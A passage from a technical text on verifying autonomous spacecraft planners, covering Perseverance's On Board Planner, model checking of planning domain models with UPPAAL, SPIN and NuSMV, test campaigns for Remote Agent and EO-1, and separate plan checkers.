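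Despite these problems, the team returned to fixed start times only for a flight software update and for solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with communication between Earth and Mars.

In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* reported a paper's larger estimate, that the scheduler raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. The meaning of this figure depends on the baseline. A comparison with sols before October 2023 would also include the effects of different terrain, different scientific work and a more experienced team. Running the same plans in a simulator with both methods would remove those differences, but the result would depend on how well the simulator predicted durations and temperatures. A gain of this size is plausible given the 7.7% from optional activities, although productivity is not the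 same as the number of activities.

Nearly all the detailed performance figures come from people at JPL who developed or operate the system. They have the best access to the data and report the system's anomalies and unused features as well as its successes. But they also had to persuade the mission to adopt it, so an independent comparison with plans that use fixed start times would be stronger evidence.

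### Predicting the sol before uplink

Reviewers can read when each activity should begin if start times are fixed, but with On Board Planner, a short preheat or a slow drive can change the rest of the schedule. If each of 16 schedule revisions had only two possible outcomes, the sol could unfold in 65,536 ways. Many would differ by only a few minutes, but reviewers could not examine them all.

JPL developed a prototype that simulates a plan many times with different activity durations. Gaines and colleagues write that the prototype could show operators the range of likely outcomes and help them set priorities. In 2022 the mission was still considering which tools to use. Such simulations are useful for finding common problems but can miss a rare combination of delays.

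At first, constraints kept activities in order, which also made the schedules more predictable. The team later allowed reordering and optional activities, and by May 2024 it had all the capabilities it wanted. The team never enabled some others that the developers had built. One would have let the scheduler choose between versions of an activity with different energy needs, and another would have extended an activity to use spare time or energy. Waldram explains that their benefits did not justify the work of testing them and preparing operators to use them.

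Some of the energy that the scheduler saves also goes to waste. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and when it is almost full, On Board Planner keeps the computer on to stop the battery from charging further. This leaves the battery with less charge than sending the surplus through resistors would. The team could use more of this energy by planning more work, but its conservative power model predicts that the charge would fall too low.

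Operators get around this by marking activities as optional, since the ground power model does not count those. A plan can therefore pass the energy check on Earth even if the predicted energy would not cover everything in it. The onboard scheduler then decides whether to run the optional activities based on the actual charge. This is reasonable for a film of dust devils, which the team can do without. The team still needs to reserve energy before uplink for work that has to happen.

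Reviewers can still check the limits on a flexible plan. In the example, they can confirm that the drive may not start before 10:15, that it has a cutoff at 13:50, and that photography may not start after 14:00. They cannot tell exactly when the drive will end, or whether the rover will spend the time before the relay pass asleep or making an optional observation.

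## Model checking the planner's domain model

Reviewers cannot read every schedule a flexible planner might produce, but they can examine the domain model it uses to build them. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) write in their preface to *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that most errors in planning systems are in these models. A planner's search engine stays largely the same across applications, but engineers have to describe each new spacecraft separately.

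If the model omits a constraint, the planner can produce a plan that satisfies the model but damages the spacecraft. The planner may also find no plan for a reasonable goal if the model is too strict.

Engineers can look for both errors with a model checker, a program that searches all reachable states of a model for a violation of a stated property. If it finds one, it returns a trace, the sequence of steps that leads to the violation. In a domain model, this trace is a plan that the model allows. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) point out in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* that testing can only show that errors exist, whereas a complete search that finds no violation proves that the model allows none.

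### A camera and its heater

Suppose a rover's camera has a focus motor that must not move when it is cold. The domain model describes the heater and the camera with two timelines.

| Timeline | Value | Duration in minutes | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | Off | Any | Warming |
| Heater | Warming | 20 | Warm |
| Heater | Warm | 5 to 30 | Off |
| Camera | Idle | Any | Taking pictures |
| Camera | Taking pictures | 10 to 15 | Idle |

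Another constraint lets the camera start taking pictures only while the heater is at Warm. The engineers forgot to require that the heater stay at Warm until the pictures are finished.

To check this model, a program first translates it into automata, which are machines that are always in exactly one state:

- Each timeline becomes an automaton, and each of its values becomes a state.
- Each permitted change of value becomes a transition between two states.
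- Each automaton has a clock that restarts when the value changes. A minimum duration blocks the transition out of a state until the clock reaches it, and a maximum duration limits how long the automaton can stay there. The heater can therefore leave Warm once its clock reads 5, and must leave by 30.
- A constraint between timelines becomes a condition on a transition. Here, the camera can leave Idle only if the heater is at Warm.

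Timed automata are automata with clocks. Removing the clocks leaves a finite-state model that represents the order of events but not the time between them.

The engineers then ask whether the camera can ever be taking pictures while the heater is not at Warm. A model checker could return this trace:

| Minute | Heater | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Idle |
| 0 | Warming | Idle |
| 20 | Warm | Idle |
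| 20 | Warm | Taking pictures |
| 25 | Off | Taking pictures |

The pictures last until at least minute 30, so the motor may move for five minutes or more without heating. A planner designed to save energy might well choose this plan, because it runs the heater for the shortest permitted time. The engineers can fix the model by forbidding the heater to leave Warm while the camera takes pictures. The model checker then finds no violation.

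The heater could switch off at any moment between minutes 25 and 50, so the model checker cannot check each possible time separately. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, groups clock values that satisfy the same limits. It stores these limits as maximum differences between clocks, much as a simple temporal network stores maximum separations between time points.

Now suppose the engineers reduce the longest time at Warm from 30 minutes to 8. If the camera starts at minute 20, the heater must switch off by minute 28, but the pictures are not finished until minute 30 at the earliest. The run reaches a dead end because the heater must leave Warm but is not allowed to until the pictures are finished. Nothing ever moves in the cold, so the model passes the first query even though no plan can deliver a set of pictures. To find this mistake, the engineers need a second query that checks whether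 the camera can ever return to Idle after taking pictures.

### Studies of the Remote Agent's planner

In 1998, Penix, Pecheur and Havelund applied this technique to simple domain models for HSTS, the planner in the Remote Agent. Cesta and colleagues report that Penix's team compared the model checkers SPIN, SMV and Murphi. The team examined whether the tools could express the planner's constraints, and checked that the models allowed desirable states and excluded forbidden ones. Their models left out time and other continuous quantities.

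Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund added time two years later in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*. Their algorithm, ddl2uppaal, translates a subset of the HSTS modelling language into timed automata. They demonstrate it on a rover that collects a rock. The rover's timeline has four values: at the spacecraft, going to the rock, picking it up, and returning. The rock's timeline has two values, at its original location and with the rover. Picking up the rock takes between 3 and 9 time units, and these limits become conditions on the rover's clock. A communication channel joins the automata for the two timelines, so the rock changes to "with the rover" when the rover finishes picking it up.

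The researchers used the model checker UPPAAL to check whether the rock could ever be with the rover. It returned a trace in which the rover leaves the spacecraft, picks up the rock and starts back. The planner HSTS produced the same sequence when given that state as a goal, and its plan achieves the goal after 8 to 39 time units. The two programs do similar work, since both look for a way to reach a specified state.

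Khatib and colleagues suggest several uses for this similarity. If UPPAAL finds that two activities that must not overlap can do so, the model is probably missing a constraint. A value that the model can never reach suggests that some constraints contradict one another. Engineers could also compare the planner's results with UPPAAL's. If only UPPAAL finds a plan for a goal, the fault may be in the planner's search.

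The example has six values in total, and Khatib and colleagues report no run times. They say their algorithm works well for models of limited size and complexity, but that complete planning models are "much too complex" to translate in full. They proposed building simplified models that would still represent the originals.

### SPIN and Earth Observing-1

Researchers at JPL searched for undesirable plans. In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) describe how to express a planner's model in Promela, the language of the SPIN model checker, and how to state formally what makes a plan desirable. They argue that, unlike the usual tests, this method gives exhaustive or at least measurable coverage.

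*Automated Testing of Planning Models*, a follow-up by Havelund, Groce and colleagues, presents Map, a program that does the translation automatically. Map accepts models for ASPEN, the JPL planner that commanded the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1). It turns each activity into a process with a beginning and an end, and SPIN tries the different orders in which the beginnings and ends can occur.

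Their small example is a rover that drills a hole, stores the results in a data buffer and transmits them to an orbiter. Drilling uses 70 units of power and transmission uses 30, while one charging activity adds 25. The rover starts with 75 units and must never have fewer than 10. Havelund and colleagues checked the model in three steps:

1. They told SPIN to prove that no plan ends with a transmission, so that any counterexample would be a plan that does. SPIN returned one in which the rover transmits before it has drilled. The transmission activity did not require the buffer to contain data, so the researchers added that condition.
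2. They ran the same query again, and SPIN found no plan at all. Even with charging, drilling and transmitting would leave the rover with 75 + 25 − 70 − 30 = 0 units. They raised the starting power to 85 and the battery's capacity from 100 to 110, and SPIN then found a plan that drills, charges and transmits.
3. They searched for any plan that transmits without drilling first, and SPIN found none.

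The second step repairs an invented model by raising its power numbers. On a real rover, engineers could raise them only if the battery held that much charge. Otherwise they would have to add more charging or cut some of the work, because an optimistic model would let the planner run the battery too low.

The EO-1 model was much larger, with well over 100 activities. Map turned about 7,300 lines of the planner's model into about 4,000 lines of Promela. The satellite has two imaging instruments that share a solid-state recorder, and the model's designers worried that one activity might read from the recorder while another was writing to it. SPIN searched twice and found no plan in which this happened.

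| States explored | Time on one processor | Time on eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

Neither search was complete. To save memory, both used bit-state hashing, which records only a small mark for each state SPIN has visited. If two different states have the same mark, SPIN treats the second as already explored and skips it. Havelund and colleagues describe the result as verification "with high probability", but they do not estimate how much of the model the searches missed. The searches still covered far more than the usual method, in which people inspect plans by hand, about 100 in the paper's example.

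Map also leaves out durations. Havelund and colleagues argue that many properties can be checked without them, and the camera model partly supports this. SPIN could find the plan that switches the heater off too early, because the error lies in the order of events, but it could not detect that 8 minutes at Warm is too short for 10 minutes of pictures. Removing time limits from a model generally makes it allow more sequences. If a complete search of this larger set finds no dangerous sequence, the timed model has none either. However, a dangerous sequence that the search finds may be impossible once the durations are restored.

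### Plans for Mars Express

Cesta and colleagues applied model checking to MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's orbiter Mars Express. MrSPOCK generates an outline plan, which the science and operations teams then refine. One timeline represents the spacecraft's operating mode. The spacecraft makes scientific observations near the lowest point of its orbit and undergoes maintenance around the highest, and it can communicate only when a ground station is available.

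Their program translates the model for two model checkers, UPPAAL and NuSMV. NuSMV has no built-in clocks, so the translation counts time in ordinary variables. An added observer automaton starts in a state that means "no violation" and moves to a failure state if, for example, maintenance takes place at the wrong point in the orbit.

To check a finished plan, the program adds an automaton that steps through the planned values at the planned times. The observer also fails if the spacecraft's model cannot follow the plan. Cesta and colleagues tested plans covering 1 to 10 days, with 45 to 335 tasks. Every run they plot finished within 20 minutes on a workstation with 2 gigabytes of memory, and UPPAAL was faster than NuSMV. But MrSPOCK is meant to plan at least a month ahead, so the tests do not show how long a full plan would take to check. The translation took seconds, whereas Cesta and colleagues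 write that engineers typically need weeks or months to translate a model by hand.

The check revealed a serious error that the developers had not known about. Maintenance periods must be between two and five orbits apart, and MrSPOCK's optimiser sometimes broke this rule. The team used the trace to find the cause and fixed the problem by changing some of the optimiser's settings.

MrSPOCK's domain model did not include this rule, which the developers had left to a specialised part of the solver. A check against the domain model alone would therefore have accepted the faulty plans. The model checker found the fault only because it was given the rule separately.

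In 2010, MrSPOCK was in advanced testing at the European Space Agency. ASPEN was already commanding EO-1 when Havelund and colleagues checked ASPEN's model. Neither study reports that its mission used model checking to approve a model or a plan for flight.

### Flexible plans as games

A flexible plan has a range of possible times for each change of value, and a model checker can explore them all. Cesta and colleagues first suggest checking whether at least one choice of times satisfies every constraint. This resembles an ordinary consistency check, so a plan can pass even if it fails for some durations the environment might set.

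A timed game removes this weakness by dividing the transitions between two players. The executive chooses when to start activities, and the environment chooses when contingent activities end. The plan passes if the executive has a winning strategy, meaning one that satisfies every constraint whatever the environment does. Having such a strategy for the start times of activities with uncertain durations corresponds to dynamic controllability.

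The environment can always win in the earlier example, where a 20-minute camera preheat must finish between 0 and 10 minutes after the drive ends. If the executive has started the preheat by minute 20, the environment makes the drive last 60 minutes. Otherwise, it ends the drive at minute 30.

In a separate paper, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues applied timed games to flexible timeline plans. They report that the approach is feasible and fast enough for static analysis, which takes place before execution. That would suit a plan made on the ground, but an onboard planner that revises its schedule many times a day leaves less time for each check.

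Morris's cubic-time algorithm is the better choice for a plan that contains only time limits, because solving a general timed game can take far longer. The game is useful when the outcome also depends on the spacecraft's state or on choices that a simple temporal network cannot express. In the camera example, the game could include the rule that the heater must not switch off while the camera is taking pictures.

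Abdeddaim, Asarin and Sighireanu studied a restricted timed game in which the system chooses when each task starts and the environment chooses how long it lasts. Their algorithm looks for a strategy in the form of a simple temporal network with uncertainty, which is much shorter than a list of responses to every situation because it leaves independent tasks unordered. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every case.

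### When there are too many states

The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the model, which researchers call state explosion. Pecheur notes that *K* processes with *N* states each have up to *N*ᴷ combined states. The camera and heater have only six combinations. Ten timelines with five values each have nearly 10 million, and twenty have about 95 trillion, which would take about 35 years to visit at the speed of the eight-processor EO-1 search. Constraints rule out many combinations, but clocks, battery levels and other quantities add more.

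Engineers can reduce the number by abstraction, leaving out details that do not affect the property. Map does some of this automatically. In the drilling example, it ignores the name of the hole, which has no effect on the plan, but keeps the depth, because drilling deeper uses more power. Engineers can also shrink the parts that matter, for instance by allowing two stored images instead of a hundred, though checking the smaller model would miss an error that appears only with a third image. Pecheur calls this preparation "the tough job".

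*Temporal Planning as Refinement-Based Model Checking* describes a method that starts with a small translation of the model and enlarges it as necessary, rather than translating the whole model at once. In experiments on standard planning problems, the translations often remained compact, and the method performed well with a model checker that directs its search towards the goal. The method should help most when a plan exists and a small translation is enough to find it. A translation that omits some possibilities cannot show that no dangerous plan exists, because that requires ruling out every possibility.

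### Errors in the translation

A model checker examines the translated model, so a mistake in the translation can invalidate the result. Map does not translate the C and C++ functions that ASPEN models call, such as the one that calculates the power needed for drilling, so someone has to rewrite them by hand. If the rewritten function underestimates the power needed, SPIN may accept plans that the planner would reject, and if it overestimates the power, SPIN may never examine plans that the planner could produce.

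An excerpt published from Cesta and colleagues' NuSMV translation shows how a translation can leave out possible plans. In the original model, an observation lasts between 36 and 68 minutes, but in the excerpt the spacecraft has to leave its observing mode at the first step after the clock reaches 36. If the clock advances one minute at a time, NuSMV would never examine a 50-minute observation and would miss any violation that occurs only in longer observations. The excerpt is simplified in other ways, so the full code may not have this problem, but a person could easily overlook such a line.

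Recent work uses mathematical proof to rule out this kind of error. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, translate a planning problem into a network of timed automata and run an efficient model checker on it. If the model checker concludes that no plan exists, a second program checks a certificate for that conclusion. Both the translation program and the certificate checker have been proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The model checker needs no such proof because the certificate checker would reject a wrong conclusion.

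A certificate that a goal is unreachable is useful when a planner fails to find a plan. ASPEN explores only some of the possible plans so that it can work quickly, so its failure does not prove that none exists. With a certificate, engineers would know that a longer search would not help and that they have to change the model or the goal. They could also check safety by making a dangerous state the goal. A certificate would then show that the model allows no plan leading to that state, but it would not cover dangers that the model does not represent.

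### Who decides which plans are undesirable

People have to supply the properties, and the usefulness of the search depends on which ones they choose. The designers of the EO-1 model already suspected a conflict over the recorder, so they knew which property to check. In the drilling example, SPIN returned the plan with the early transmission because the researchers had requested a plan that transmits. They recognised the plan as wrong from their own informal idea of what the rover should do.

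Flight rules are an obvious source of properties to check, because engineers write them to protect the spacecraft rather than to help a planner find plans. If one person writes both the domain model and the properties, they may leave the same constraint out of both. A second engineer working from the hardware documents is more likely to notice a missing constraint, such as the need to keep the focus motor warm until it stops.

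Checking broad properties can produce false alarms. Cesta and colleagues give the example of a property requiring every scientific observation to lead eventually to communication with Earth. The operating modes listed in their paper would fail this check, because the spacecraft may point towards Earth indefinitely without communicating. A planner with the goal of returning the data would not choose such a plan, so the failure does not necessarily reveal a fault in the model.

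*Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) points out that an unrestricted search can return traces that a sound planner would never produce, and proposes including the planning goal in the check. The model checker then reports only violations that could occur in a plan for that goal. Engineers therefore don't have to tighten the model to exclude harmless traces, which would risk removing useful plans as well. However, the result holds only for the goals that were checked. EO-1 generated new goals whenever it detected a flood or a fire, so its engineers would have had to check each kind of goal it might generate.

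## Testing a planner whose plans nobody will review

Model checking can show that a domain model allows no dangerous plan, but it does not check the program that uses the model. The planner's code may contain mistakes, and it has to work with the software that controls heating, power and communication. Engineers therefore also run the planner on sample inputs and examine the plans it returns. If the planner will run onboard, these tests have to give engineers enough evidence to trust plans it has not made yet.

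A small change in the input can alter the whole plan. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that Perseverance's schedule depends on how long activities take, whether they succeed, how warm the hardware is, and how much time and energy remain. In flight, the On Board Planner has run between 5 and 55 times a sol, and each run starts from whatever happened under the previous schedule.

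Engineers have published accounts of test campaigns for three onboard planners: the Remote Agent's planner, the On Board Planner, and CASPER, which is based on ASPEN and ran on the Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite.

### When the planner returns no plan

A planner can fail by returning a wrong plan or by returning none within its time limit. If Deep Space 1's planner returned no plan, the spacecraft could wait on standby indefinitely without harm, according to *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000). But for a spacecraft that has to fire its engine at a certain minute to enter orbit, a missing plan could end the mission.

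The Remote Agent's planner searched by backtracking, undoing earlier choices when they led to a conflict. The number of choices can grow exponentially, so for some inputs a plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time. Tests could show only that such inputs were rare. Shortly before the flight, the team identified 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near or between them. These cases revealed two new bugs. The team also concluded that the planner would find no plan for 0.5% of possible start times.

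Perseverance's scheduler avoids this problem because it never backtracks. Each step has a limit that depends on the size of the input, so every run must end. For large plans, the most important term in the developers' formula for its running time simplifies to

(8 + 128(1 + *p*)³) *n*³,

where *n* is the number of activities and *p* the number of preheats. Doubling the number of activities makes this term eight times as large, and adding one preheat to a plan that had none makes it more than seven times as large. The developers aimed for runs of less than 30 seconds, with 60 seconds as the upper limit. They also limited how often the scheduler can run, so that it leaves enough processor time for other software. The formula dates from 2017, before the flight version existed, and engineers later measured the flight software's speed on a testbed with the rover's type of computer.

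This analysis shows that the scheduler always finishes, but it may still produce a poor schedule. A conflict that would have left Deep Space 1 without a plan might leave Perseverance with a plan that omits the rover's drive. Testers therefore had to check what each schedule contained as well as whether the scheduler produced one.

### Choosing cases from billions of inputs

Smith and colleagues described the input to the Remote Agent's planner with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the health of the camera and the duration of turns. When a parameter could take any value in a wide range, an engineer chose a few values based on experience, or a low, a middle and a high one. The chosen values still allowed about 30 billion combinations, although operational rules excluded some.

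The team reduced this number with all-pairs testing, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. For three parameters with two values each, a full test takes eight cases, but four cover all the pairs:

| Case | Engine start-up | Time until the next picture session | Turn to the first asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | Long | Long |
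| 2 | Long | Short | Short |
| 3 | Short | Long | Short |
| 4 | Short | Short | Long |

The saving grows with the number of parameters, and a few hundred cases are enough for 80 parameters. But none of the four cases above combines a long start-up and a long turn with little time before the pictures, which is the hardest combination to schedule. The real planner had a bug that depended on these same three quantities. The all-pairs tests missed it, and the team found it by chance while integrating the software.

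When an all-pairs case failed, the cause was often hard to find because the case differed from the normal input in several ways. The team therefore added "all-values" cases, each changing one parameter of an input known to produce a valid plan. There were 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 cases for the planner's interfaces. These add up to 267, although the paper gives the total as 289.

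In *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004) calculated that even if each parameter had only one normal value and one failure value, there would be 2³⁶ combinations to test, or more than 68 billion. At three hours per test, one computer would need more than 20 million years.

Cichy's team instead took a standard mission scenario and varied it at random. Each parameter had a nominal range, a wider off-nominal range, and extreme values that represented failures. The time to take an image, for example, had a nominal range of 6 to 10 seconds, an off-nominal range of 3 to 13 seconds, and extremes of 0 and 60 seconds. The team drew values from a normal distribution that placed about 95% of them within the off-nominal limits. This distribution would practically never produce a 60-second image, which is about 20 standard deviations from the centre, so the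 team also made test sets that favoured unusual values. In some runs it also changed the simulated spacecraft's state, sometimes at moments unrelated to any command.

All-pairs testing covers every pair of the chosen values, but larger combinations occur only by chance. Random variation can produce a three-way combination like the one behind the Remote Agent's engine bug, but it does not guarantee any particular combination.

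Perseverance's engineers decided that scenarios like those for EO-1 would not be enough, because the rover is more complex and its surroundings and activities are less predictable. Most of their tests were functional, each targeting a single capability, such as heating or the handover from one plan to the next. Parjan and Gaines report in *In OBP We Trust* that 32 sets of test cases, called verification activities, covered the first release's 154 requirements. Reich and Chien later counted 35 sets with 182 test cases, covering 139 requirements and items of software guidance. Neither source explains the difference, but the later count may include work on the second release.

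### Old plans as test cases

The Remote Agent's engineers had no earlier flights of such a planner to draw on. Perseverance's engineers did most of the testing for the first release of On Board Planner in spring 2022, when the rover had been on Mars for more than a year. They converted plans that the rover had executed between sols 100 and 600 into the new format and reran them in simulation with On Board Planner in control.

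The EO-1 team also had CASPER plan past science requests and compared the resulting commands with those the ground team had sent for the same requests. If two commands came in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. The team also compared the commands' predicted effects with the satellite's recorded telemetry, which could reveal a wrong number in the model.

Old plans contain combinations of activities that a tester might not think of. But operators wrote Perseverance's plans for fixed start times and gave each activity a generous duration, so the plans may seldom test how well a scheduler moves activities. Reich and Chien write that the project dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, which uses many runs with randomly varied inputs, because real plans and flight data had made it unnecessary. Their reasoning is convincing for ordinary sols, but less so for a rare combination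 such as a late drive, an unusually cold morning and a low battery, which may not have occurred in the first 600 sols.

### Where the tests ran

Ordinary workstations can run many tests quickly, but some faults appear only on the spacecraft's own processor and operating system. Cichy and colleagues used both kinds of computer. In the first six months of testing, their automated system simulated more than six years of operations. The team cleared a software version for flight only after it had run without an identified failure for one simulated year on workstations, one month on single-board computers with the flight operating system, and one week on the flight testbeds, which ran in real time.

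These requirements allow a rough estimate of how often faults could still occur. If failures happen independently at a constant rate, a year without any gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about three a year, while a week without any gives the same confidence only that it is below about three a week. Faults specific to the flight computer could therefore have been much more frequent than the workstation results suggested, although earlier versions of the software had also run on the flight testbeds.

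Testing the Remote Agent's planner was limited more by people's time than by computer time. The testers ran the planner inside the Remote Agent software, with simulators for navigation and attitude control, and automated oracles checked the results. A full test cycle took 5.6 weeks of work, but running the cases and analysis programs took only 0.1 of a week. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, and another week and a half reviewing the results.

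Perseverance's engineers automated more of this work and could leave a whole set of cases to run unattended. They ran most of their official tests in a software-only simulation of the rover that was six to eight times faster than real time. They used a testbed with real flight computers for tests of speed and some tests of heating.

### One failed activity and the activities after it

Parjan and Gaines describe a test of whether one activity's failure would also stop later activities that depend on it. Besides dependencies that require the earlier activity to succeed, the test used two other kinds. A "finished" dependency is met once the earlier activity has ended, whether or not it succeeded. A "finished or not scheduled" dependency is also met if that activity is missing from the schedule.

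| Activity | Condition for starting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Fails on the tester's command |
| B | None | Runs |
| C | A has succeeded and B has finished | Drops out of the schedule |
| D | C has finished or is not scheduled | Runs |
| E | D has finished or is not scheduled | Runs |

The first schedule contained all five activities. After the tester made A fail, C could no longer meet its condition, so the planner left C out of the next schedule but kept D and E. D has to wait for C only when C is in the schedule, which still keeps the activities in order. If D had required C to finish, the planner would have left D out too.

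The team tested this structure because the engineers who plan drives intended to use it. The result shows that the software applies the conditions correctly, but operators still have to choose the right ones. For example, if C were a drive and D the photography at the new location, D would run even after the drive had dropped out of the plan, and the rover would photograph its old location instead.

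Another case in the same set used a condition on an activity X that did not exist. The plan let B start if A had succeeded or if X was not scheduled. The software treats every condition on an unknown activity as false, even the condition that X was not scheduled, so B could start only if A had succeeded. If an operator mistypes an activity's number, this rule may hold an activity back unnecessarily, but it will not let one start too early.

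### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues recorded which tests found each defect in the Remote Agent's planner:

| Kind of defect | Found by all-values cases | Found only by all-pairs cases | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planner's search engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

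Test cases that changed one value at a time found more than half of the 193 defects. The all-pairs cases found another 25, and almost half of these were failures to find a plan in time. Smith and colleagues suggest that such failures often arise when several constraints interact, so a single unusual value is less likely to cause them. The last column includes the interface tests and bugs people came across during development. It accounts for half of the interface and search-engine defects, so the main test cases were much better at finding problems in the plans than in the surrounding software.

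On Perseverance, engineers found and resolved 57 anomalies in the first release, according to Parjan and Gaines. Several critical ones involved preheating or the maintenance heating that keeps hardware warm while it is in use. Reich and Chien explain that this part of the software is difficult because the flight computer hands control of the heaters to a separate unit when the rover goes to sleep, and because the software has no information about how far heat has spread through the hardware if a preheat stops early. To test such cases, engineers fed the software false temperature readings and changed the tables from which it calculates heating times.

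The team fixed some anomalies in the software and worked around others, for example by adding a flight rule. A flight rule can be sensible if changing the software would risk new errors. But the bug then stays on board, and the rover is protected only if a person or a program checks the rule before each uplink.

Heating also caused problems in flight. Of six anomaly reports about failed activities, Waldram attributes three and a half to heating, apparently because one report had two causes. Some of these problems came from new ground procedures for preparing heating data, so more tests of the onboard software alone might not have prevented them.

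Cichy and colleagues do not report how many defects their tests found. Chien writes in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022) that most anomalies during EO-1's autonomous operations were systems engineering problems that appeared in the software, rather than basic programming errors. EO-1 used the software for more than 12 years instead of the planned six months.

### Changes after the cases were chosen

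The Remote Agent team released a new version of the software every six to eight weeks. Each release changed at least one of the planner's interfaces, sometimes without notice, and updating the tests took about half of the testers' effort. Some test cases no longer gave the planner the intended input, so they could pass or fail for the wrong reason.

A larger change came just before the flight. The team had designed its test cases around two expected sets of goals, one for 12 hours and the other for six days. For operational reasons, the project replaced the six-day set with a two-day one, removed five goals and moved others. Smith and colleagues write that the new goals exposed no new bugs, but also that the tighter schedule made the planner backtrack more and caused new failures in which it found no plan. Both statements can be true if they regarded these failures as a known limit of the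 search rather than as bugs, but they do not say whether they did.

Testing a wider range of goals would have reduced this risk. Smith and colleagues calculated that, with three values for each parameter, all-pairs testing of any set with up to three goals of each type would need 175 cases, fewer than they ran. They would also have needed software to generate the goals and reject impossible combinations, because a planner's failure to achieve an impossible goal is not a defect.

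Perseverance's project also had to change its software late. Tests of the whole system showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than the team had expected, so the developers brought forward a feature they had postponed to the second release. With it, operators can send up to 100 activities, but the scheduler considers only a limited number at once and adds more as earlier ones finish. Engineers tested the feature with plans of 20 activities and limits of ten and five. The functional tests could not have revealed the need for it, because they compared the software with requirements that did not yet include it.

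### From testbed to flight

The EO-1 team gave its software control of the satellite in stages. In March 2003 the team tested only the cloud-detection software onboard. In July the satellite executed command sequences that CASPER had generated on the ground, and in October the onboard software commanded a calibration image. The first autonomous science observation followed in January 2004.

Perseverance's team first used a nearly identical rover on Earth. That rover ran a plan for remote observations in July 2022 and a plan with a drive in November. The trials on Mars took place between May and July 2023:

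1. On Board Planner controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes. It started some activities early or late and aborted one that ran too long. These were dummy activities that moved no hardware.
2. In the next trial, it also handled communication windows, sleep and waking, and preheating, again with dummy activities.
3. Finally, it controlled the rover for an entire sol with real scientific and engineering work.

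In an August 2023 rehearsal on the Earth rover, the team fully met 18 of 19 objectives. It partly met the other, which concerned heating that continues during the handover from one plan to the next. Operational use began less than two months later. The team tested the second release, which allowed reordering, while the first was in use.

These trials could reveal mistakes in the simulators and gaps in the operators' procedures that software tests alone might miss. But they covered only a few sols, and the team prepared the plans for the Mars trials well in advance rather than during a normal planning shift.

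### How far the evidence reaches

Each functional test shows that the software behaved as required in one chosen situation. Engineers can reasonably extend the result to similar situations, but they will find it hard to judge which situations are similar, because small changes can alter a whole schedule. Smith and colleagues had no formal measure of how much of the domain model their tests had covered. They suggest counting how many of the model's constraints the test plans use. Engineers could use such a count to find untested constraints, but not constraints missing from the model.

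Chien reports that even the Space Shuttle's thoroughly checked flight software had about 0.1 defects left per thousand lines of code, and that a broader survey of software found 1.4. Perseverance's scheduler has about 56,000 lines, so at these rates it would have between 6 and 78 defects left after testing. Of the six reports about failed activities, Waldram attributes only one and a half directly to the scheduler's software, although some of the heating problems may also be flaws in it. That is fewer than even the lower estimate of 6, but flight reports can reveal only flaws that conditions on Mars have triggered.

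No anomaly forced the team back to fixed start times in the 384 plans up to September 2025, which involved 10,688 scheduling runs. If every plan had the same independent chance of forcing a return, this record would give 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.8%. The rover runs nearly 200 plans a year, so a chance just under that limit would still mean one or two returns a year. The team can also work around a fault without returning to fixed start times, so the record is weaker evidence that the software has no serious faults.

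The estimate applies only if future plans and conditions resemble past ones. The first months provide little evidence about reordering, because the team did not yet allow it. The record provides no evidence about features the team has never enabled, and limited evidence about winters in which the ageing power source leaves the rover with less energy than it has had in any sol so far.

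## Verifying the planner or checking each plan

Engineers use model checking and test campaigns to try to show in advance that every plan the planner can produce is acceptable. They can instead leave the planner unverified and have a simpler, separate program check each plan before the spacecraft executes it.

To verify the planner, engineers have to show that for every possible combination of goals and spacecraft state, it returns either an acceptable plan or no plan. To rely on a checker, they have to show that it never accepts a plan that is unacceptable for the given goals and state. They also have to ensure that the executive runs only accepted plans.

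The claim about the checker does not depend on the planner, so it holds whether *p* comes from a search algorithm, a person or a language model, and it still holds after engineers rewrite the search. This is useful when the software changes often, as it did on the Remote Agent.

### Finding a plan and checking one

Suppose 20 observations need the same camera, and each has its own window of permitted times. There are 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 77 years to try them all. A good planner rules out most orders without trying them, but no known method is fast for every set of windows.

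A checker that receives a finished plan only has to sort the observations by start time, compare the end of each with the start of the next, and compare each observation with its window. This takes fewer than 150 comparisons. The checker also needs no code for choosing activities or undoing choices, so engineers have less to review.

Checking each plan has less of an advantage with some planners. Perseverance's scheduler never backtracks, so it is already fast. A checker for its schedules would have to predict temperatures and battery charge, and the models for those predictions could make the checker nearly as complicated as the scheduler. Flexible plans also take more work to check than plans with fixed times, because the checker has to cover every start time and duration the plan allows.

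### The test oracle for Remote Agent plans

*Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* (Feather and Smith, 1999) describes the planchecker, a program that checked the plans Deep Space 1's planner produced. It loaded a plan's activities into a database and turned each constraint in the planner's model into a database query. Feather and Smith expected this to work because running queries on one plan is far easier than searching for a plan.

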